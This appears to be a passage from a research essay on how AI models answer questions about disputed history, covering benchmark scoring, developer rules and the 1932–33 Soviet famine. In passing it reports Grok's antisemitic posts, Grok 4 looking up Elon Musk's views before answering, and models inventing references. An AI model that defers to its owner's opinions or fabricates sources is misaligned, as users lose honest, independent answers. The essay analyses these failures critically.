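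Reasoning helped some models. It raised the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but lowered it slightly for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. Without reasoning, one of these two gave 1818 as Frederick Douglass's year of birth and mentioned 1817 as an alternative. With reasoning, it called 1818 the accepted year and left out 1817. Reasoning can evidently lead a weak model to pick one side of a disagreement it would otherwise have reported, which may be part of what Fane and Surdeanu observed.

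Yet the answer about Douglass that scored lower was arguably not much worse. Historians prefer 1818 because a slaveholder's ledger records the birth, while 1817 was Douglass's own guess. Other questions have the same flaw. Early reports gave 78 votes for New Zealand's marriage bill at its first reading. The corrected count was 80, but a model had to give both numbers for full marks, and none did. The test therefore partly rewards models for repeating errors, and it is not mainly about history. When asked about the worldwide death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, a well-known historical uncertainty, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million.

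Models can also overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they tended to do this when tested on arguments from online debates. A general instruction to mention more perspectives would make that error worse, and could bring false balance back to settled events.

### Why one accuracy score is not enough

Most history benchmarks test neither error, because they ask for a fact and mark it right or wrong. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five of them and found that scores fell sharply when the questions were unlikely to have been in the training data, when they covered the world and not just the West, and when models had to write an answer instead of picking one. He concluded that the leading models were not capable of historical reasoning. He submitted the paper in November 2025, so that conclusion may not hold for newer models.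 His criticism of the tests still applies, because a model that scores well on familiar multiple-choice questions may just be recognizing the answers.

One well-known history test, *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, records how good the evidence is. It uses a databank on 600 past societies and asks whether a society had a certain characteristic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* lists the possible answers as present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent. A model can therefore get credit for knowing that experts have inferred something without direct evidence, but it cannot answer that the experts disagree. GPT-4-Turbo did best of the seven older models tested, scoring 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25.

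Adding disputed events to a benchmark would not solve the problem if researchers combined all the results into one score. For example, a benchmark might test three models. The first always gives a single account, which is the accepted one wherever an event is settled. The second always presents two accounts as equally sound. The third can usually tell settled events from disputed ones.

| Model | Correct on settled events | Correct on disputed events | Overall, if 90% are settled | Overall, if half are settled |
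|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one account | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Always gives two | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If nine in ten events are settled, the model that never acknowledges a dispute scores highest. If half are settled, it ties with the model that always reports a dispute, although the first would deny that historians disagree about the outbreak of war in 1914 and the second would present Holocaust denial as a respectable opinion. A developer could raise a model's overall score by making either error more common, depending on the mix of events. Reporting the two error rates separately would reveal this.

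A fact-checking system's average score can hide large differences between types of claims. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), one system scored 0.83 out of 1 on false claims and 0.73 on true ones, but only 0.18 on claims with conflicting evidence. Another scored zero on that last category. The paper suggests that the category is poorly defined, so the labels may partly explain the low scores.

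Some newer tests separate the categories. *DeflectBench* (2026), which studies fallacies in models' arguments, sorts its 80 claims into true, consensus opinion, genuinely contested and false. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how often models make overconfident claims when the documents they are given conflict. A history benchmark could use both ideas. Historians could assign the labels and date them, so that others can update them when scholars change their minds.

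Model judges would especially need checking on disputed events. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when acting as judges. Such a judge might mark down a sound answer about the outbreak of war in 1914 because it did not say who was to blame. Giving the judge a historian's summary of the main positions, as HistoricalMisinfo does with its two accounts, would reduce this risk.

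The labels would also have to apply to single claims rather than whole events, for the same reason as in the Armenian case. An answer on Kyshtym might hedge about the explosion and then give an exact death toll, which nobody knows. A single label for the event could not show both errors.

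## Rules that developers and governments set for models on disputed history

A developer's instructions partly determine whether its model tends to treat settled events as disputed or disputed ones as settled. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each publish some of their instructions to models, and in 2025 the US government set conditions for the models its agencies buy. None of these texts covers history at length, so readers have to infer how they apply to disputed events from general passages on neutrality, honesty and sources.

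### What the texts require

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told them to describe significant views fairly and to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", which is close to Wikipedia's rule of due weight. The model should answer plainly where no valid opposing view exists. OpenAI also counted it as lying to withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding, which would rule out most sanitisation.

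Two of OpenAI's examples concern history. In the first, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre. OpenAI marked a refusal as a violation, along with an answer that described the square as a place for parades and celebrations. In the second, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer provides one but mentions that forced collectivisation, purges and the Gulag killed millions.

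These rules are weaker than they look, because OpenAI gives each one a level of authority. The rule behind the Tiananmen example, "No topic is off limits", has the lowest level, so context alone can override it. The rules on objectivity and lying are one level higher, and an operator can override them with an explicit instruction. In another example, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may never find out. A state broadcaster could try the same with the Armenian genocide, though OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. In ChatGPT, the model must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions that would keep users from forming informed opinions. OpenAI also pledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

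OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since. On 18 August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This is relevant to questions like the one Grok answered about disinfection rooms at Auschwitz. On 29 October it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

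In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its older list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document addressed to the model. It compares the model's role to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people across political divides. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information where the evidence is ambiguous or people's values differ, and to be able to argue a position in terms that its supporters would accept. Anthropic adds that this does not license "false balance", and that Claude should state clear facts plainly and follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with experts. Anthropic gives reasons for its values and advice on difficult trade-offs, so much depends on the model's judgement of whether the evidence is clear. The constitution's examples, the roundness of the earth and the ethics of abortion, are easy to classify.

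Anthropic has also described training Claude for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Fortune (2025) reported this in November, when the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Treating competing accounts of a settled event equally would be false balance, so the constitution's exception for clear evidence has to take priority.

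xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which are much shorter. In July 2025 they told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. On contentious topics, Grok 4 was to look for sources representing "all parties and stakeholders", according to The Decoder. On the Armenian genocide, that would include the Turkish government. Later that month xAI added that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted.

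The published prompts are not a complete record. xAI partly blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison (2026) points out that this line does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, and describes the company's process for publishing them as manual and inadequate. Unless xAI has changed that process, readers can't be sure that Grok is running on the prompts published today.

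President Trump signed the US order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires models that agencies buy to give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and not to favour "ideological dogmas". Supporters of the order could cite a real failure from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform, apparently because Google had tuned it to show a variety of people. Google suspended the feature.

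In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must obtain documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. The guidance mostly concerns paperwork, and neither it nor the order explains how an official should decide whether an account of the past is accurate.

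OpenAI and Anthropic also both admit that models don't reliably do what these documents ask. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Such tests are hard to grade. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether answers complied with written principles but agreed only moderately, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. Short prompts can still have a large effect. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that by 11 July 2025 xAI's prompt changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, however, so a prompt does not fully override training.

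### What historians know about the famine of 1932–33

These texts, and the national laws that apply to some models, contain five policies for disputed history. A model can state the scholarly consensus, present the main perspectives, follow the law and official account of the user's country, judge the evidence for itself, or guide the reader to the sources. The policies lead to much the same answer on easy questions, but to different answers on whether the Soviet famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine was a genocide.

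Historians agree on a good deal about the famine. It killed between about 5.5 and 8 million people across the Soviet Union. Most estimates for Ukraine are between 3.5 and 4 million. Kazakhstan lost about 1.5 million people, a larger share of its population than Ukraine lost. Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms and took grain they needed to live on. It cut off trade to villages that missed their quotas, and in January 1933 it barred peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a largely Ukrainian region of southern Russia, to look for food. It kept exporting grain and denied that there was a famine. Some historians give more weight than others to the poor harvest of 1932, but specialists broadly agree that state policy turned hardship into mass death.

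Historians disagree about what Stalin intended. Andrea Graziosi argues that he did not plan the wider Soviet famine, but that from the autumn of 1932 he used hunger to break Ukraine while purging its Communist Party and cultural institutions. Graziosi calls this genocide, as does Norman Naimark in *Stalin's Genocides* (2010). R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), describe a brutal leadership that had not expected a famine and was trying to industrialise whatever the consequences. They point out that this leadership repeatedly lowered Ukraine's grain quota and sent some food and seed in 1933. Robert Conquest, whose *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) did most to bring the genocide argument to Western readers, later wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft that he did not believe Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose. He thought Stalin could have prevented it but put other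 Soviet interests first.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of genocide. The 1948 convention protects national and ethnic groups but not peasants, so it may cover the famine if Stalin was punishing Ukrainians, but not if he was punishing peasants who resisted. Anne Applebaum, in *Red Famine* (2017), argues that the famine fits Raphael Lemkin's original, broader idea of genocide but is hard to fit into the convention, which Soviet diplomats had helped to narrow. Michael Ellman considers Stalin clearly guilty of crimes against humanity, and thinks whether he was also guilty of genocide depends on how strictly one defines it.

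The table shows where each policy appears and what a model that followed it alone might answer.

| Policy | Where it appears | Answer on the famine |
|---|---|---|
| State the consensus | Model Spec, for factual questions; Claude's constitution, where evidence is clear | Soviet policy caused millions of deaths. Historians have not agreed to call it genocide. |
| Present the main perspectives | Model Spec; Claude's constitution; Grok's prompts | Graziosi and Naimark say yes, Davies and Wheatcroft say no, and these are their reasons. |
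| Follow the user's country | China's rules; the Model Spec, as far as local law requires | Yes in Kyiv, no in Moscow |
| Judge the evidence afresh | Grok's prompts; partly Claude's constitution | Yes or no, with the model's own reasons |
| Guide the reader to the sources | No document's main rule, though OpenAI asks for citations where appropriate | Here are the decrees, Stalin's letters and the text of the convention. |

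The US order could support the first policy or the fourth, because it demands accuracy without choosing a way to establish it.

### Reporting what historians think

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker makes perhaps the best argument for relying on consensus. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), he reasons that when a large and varied group of historians agree without coercion, the most likely explanation is that they know something. People who differ in nationality, politics and temperament share few biases that could lead them to the same mistake. The argument applies well to the Soviet state's responsibility for the famine, since Conquest and Davies disagreed about most other things but agreed on that.

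There is no such agreement on whether the famine was genocide. A model instructed to always state the consensus may present one view as the consensus anyway, perhaps the one that appears more often in its training text. Or it may give only the death toll and the grain quotas, which would tell a user who asked about genocide nothing about the dispute. The policy works only if the model can report that there is a consensus on some claims and not on others.

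OpenAI defends the second policy by appealing to autonomy. It considers forming opinions a core part of being a person, so it thinks a model should help users reach conclusions without pressing its own on them. In February 2025, OpenAI argued for objectivity by default and a willingness to explore any topic from any perspective. A year later, it also argued against a company deciding moral questions for everyone. The argument has some merit when a single model serves hundreds of millions of people, because a slight slant in its answers would reach all of them.

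For the famine, this policy produces the most useful short answer, provided the model chooses the right perspectives. "Ukraine considers it a genocide and Russia does not" is true but misleading, because it presents a disagreement about evidence and definitions as a dispute between two nations. The scholars involved include Graziosi, who is Italian, Naimark, who is American, and Davies, who was British. The model should mention the old Soviet claim that there was no famine only as part of the history of the cover-up, not as one of the perspectives.

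OpenAI's standard divides attention among views by how widely they are accepted and how well the evidence supports them, but these two criteria can conflict. More than twenty national parliaments or governments have recognised the Ukrainian famine as genocide, many of them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This shows wide acceptance, but a vote taken in solidarity with Ukraine is not evidence of what Stalin intended in 1932. A model should report the votes as political acts and weigh historians' arguments separately.

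### Following the user's country

Governments make a serious argument for the third policy. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked those who supply AI abroad to respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. The argument is stronger when a democracy makes it. Ukraine's elected parliament declared the famine a genocide in 2006, after Moscow had forbidden Ukrainians to discuss it for decades. An American company has no obvious right to overrule Ukrainians on their own history.

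But a country's official account can be hard to identify. In January 2010 a Kyiv court found Stalin and six other officials guilty of genocide. That April, Ukraine's new president, Viktor Yanukovych, told the Council of Europe's assembly that it would be wrong to call the famine a genocide of one people, although the 2006 law recognising it as genocide was still in force. Britain's House of Commons passed a motion in 2023 recognising the famine as genocide, but the British government holds that only a court can decide. In Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, the answer depends on which of the two countries the model follows. The occupation authorities removed the city's monument to the famine's victims in October 2022.

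Even where the official account is clear, a user in Moscow who was given only that account would learn that Russia's parliament found no proof in 2008 that the famine was organised along ethnic lines, but not that respected historians disagree. A relative in Kyiv who asked the same model would get the opposite answer, stated just as confidently, and neither would have any reason to suspect a dispute.

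A model can obey a law without adopting the government's view. A law that forbids only a false statement, such as France's law on Holocaust denial, doesn't stop a model from being accurate. If a law requires the model to withhold something true, the company can at least tell users that local law has limited the answer. OpenAI commits to being transparent when it significantly changes a model's behaviour in its own products because of local laws. Ukraine's 2006 law calls public denial of the famine unlawful but sets no penalty, so a model in Kyiv could probably explain both what the law declares and what Davies and Wheatcroft argue.

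### Judging afresh, or sending the reader to the documents

Supporters of the fourth policy can point out that whole professions have been wrong, as most American historians were about Reconstruction. A model that only repeats the accepted view will also be slow to reflect new research. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33*, by Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian, compared death rates across Soviet provinces and districts. Areas with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher famine mortality, inside and outside the Ukrainian republic, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as weather and grain production. By their rough calculation, bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine. A model that could evaluate such a study would be more useful than one that repeated the accepted view until textbooks changed.

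Such a model would still have difficulty reaching a verdict. The study is strong evidence that policy hit Ukrainians harder, and it makes it less plausible that bad weather or general brutality alone explains what happened. It does not show that anyone meant to destroy them as a group. The verdict also depends on whether "intent" requires that Stalin wanted these deaths, or only that he knew about them and carried on. Further evidence about 1933 cannot settle which meaning to use. A "yes" or "no" from the model therefore relies on one of these definitions, and the user may not realise it.

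A model's judgement may also be less independent than its instructions suggest. Before xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions. Willison reproduced this on his first attempt with a question about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. The new instruction may have stopped those searches, but it could not remove the influence of the training text or the rest of the prompt.

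History teachers tend to favour the fifth policy. The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) treats a chatbot's output as something to check against evidence, and favours teaching students to do this over banning the tools. Because it is written for teachers, it gives developers no rule for disputed events, but it implies that a good answer should let the reader check it. The fifth policy also best respects a reader who distrusts the developer, because the documents are the same whoever recommends them.

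For the famine, a model could cite the directive of 22 January 1933 that closed Ukraine's borders to peasants, and Stalin's letter of August 1932 warning his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine", but it would need to explain both. The directive blames the peasants' flight on enemies of Soviet power and Polish agents, which is evidence of what Stalin's circle believed or wanted officials to believe, but not of why hungry people were leaving. Historians who accept the genocide argument read the letter as a sign that Stalin saw Ukraine as a national threat, while others read it as worry about grain and a weak local party.

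Most readers won't work out for themselves who wrote a source and why. In a 1991 study by the psychologist Sam Wineburg, eight historians and eight able high-school students read documents about the battle of Lexington, the first of the American Revolution. The historians checked who had written a document before reading it, or took the author into account, 98 per cent of the time. The students did so 31 per cent of the time, a large gap, though the groups were small. A model that lists sources should therefore explain who wrote them and why, and what each side takes them to prove. It should also open the sources before listing them, because models sometimes invent references.

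### Whose experts, and are they free to disagree?

The policies that rely on expertise don't define who counts as an expert. Economic historians of the Soviet Union, historians of Ukraine, genocide scholars and international lawyers have all written about the 1932–33 famine in Ukraine, and they apply different standards. When a state is accused of genocide and no written plan exists, the International Court of Justice requires that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference from what happened. A historian can conclude that Stalin probably meant to destroy part of the Ukrainian nation and still expect the case to fail in court. "Many historians of Ukraine call it genocide, but it would be hard to prove under the court's standard" is therefore a more informative answer than "Experts disagree."

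Surveying more people does not settle whose consensus a model should use. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour on sensitive subjects, and they agreed with the Model Spec's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Surveys like this can help a developer choose a tone that people in different countries find fair, but they can't establish what happened in Ukraine in 1932. Nearly all historians in Ukraine take one side, while those in Western Europe and North America are divided. A model should report both facts and specify which group each one describes.

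Tucker's argument works only if historians are free to disagree. In Russia they now take a considerable risk when they contradict the state on Stalin's crimes, as the treatment of Memorial shows. If historians in Moscow would reject the term "genocide" whether or not the evidence supported it, their agreement is not evidence that the term is wrong. Earlier Russian judgements may still deserve attention. Viktor Kondrashin, who argues that the famine was a tragedy shared by several Soviet peoples, developed that view when the archives were open and critics could answer him. He also edited large collections of Soviet documents on the famine. Russia's archive agency had a motive for publishing them, as the German Foreign Office did for publishing its own documents after the First World War. A reader should therefore ask what the editors left out, but the documents remain usable.

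The same test applies to Ukraine, though less severely. The state has declared the answer by law, and few historians there would want to argue the other side while Russia is attacking the country, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in peacetime. Much of their archival work is excellent, and foreign historians who reach different conclusions rely on it. The best guide to the state of the question is therefore the debate in places where historians can argue either side without risking their jobs or liberty, and historians in those places still disagree.

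None of the published texts gives a model much help when a government controls the people who would normally count as reliable sources. OpenAI's passage on objectivity refers to "reliable sources" but doesn't address that case. The US order raises the problem in a milder form. Officials must judge whether a purchased chatbot accurately describes slavery in Washington's household, and they work for the administration that removed the panels about it in Philadelphia. They could refer complaints about the chatbot's accuracy to historians outside government, but the order does not require them to.
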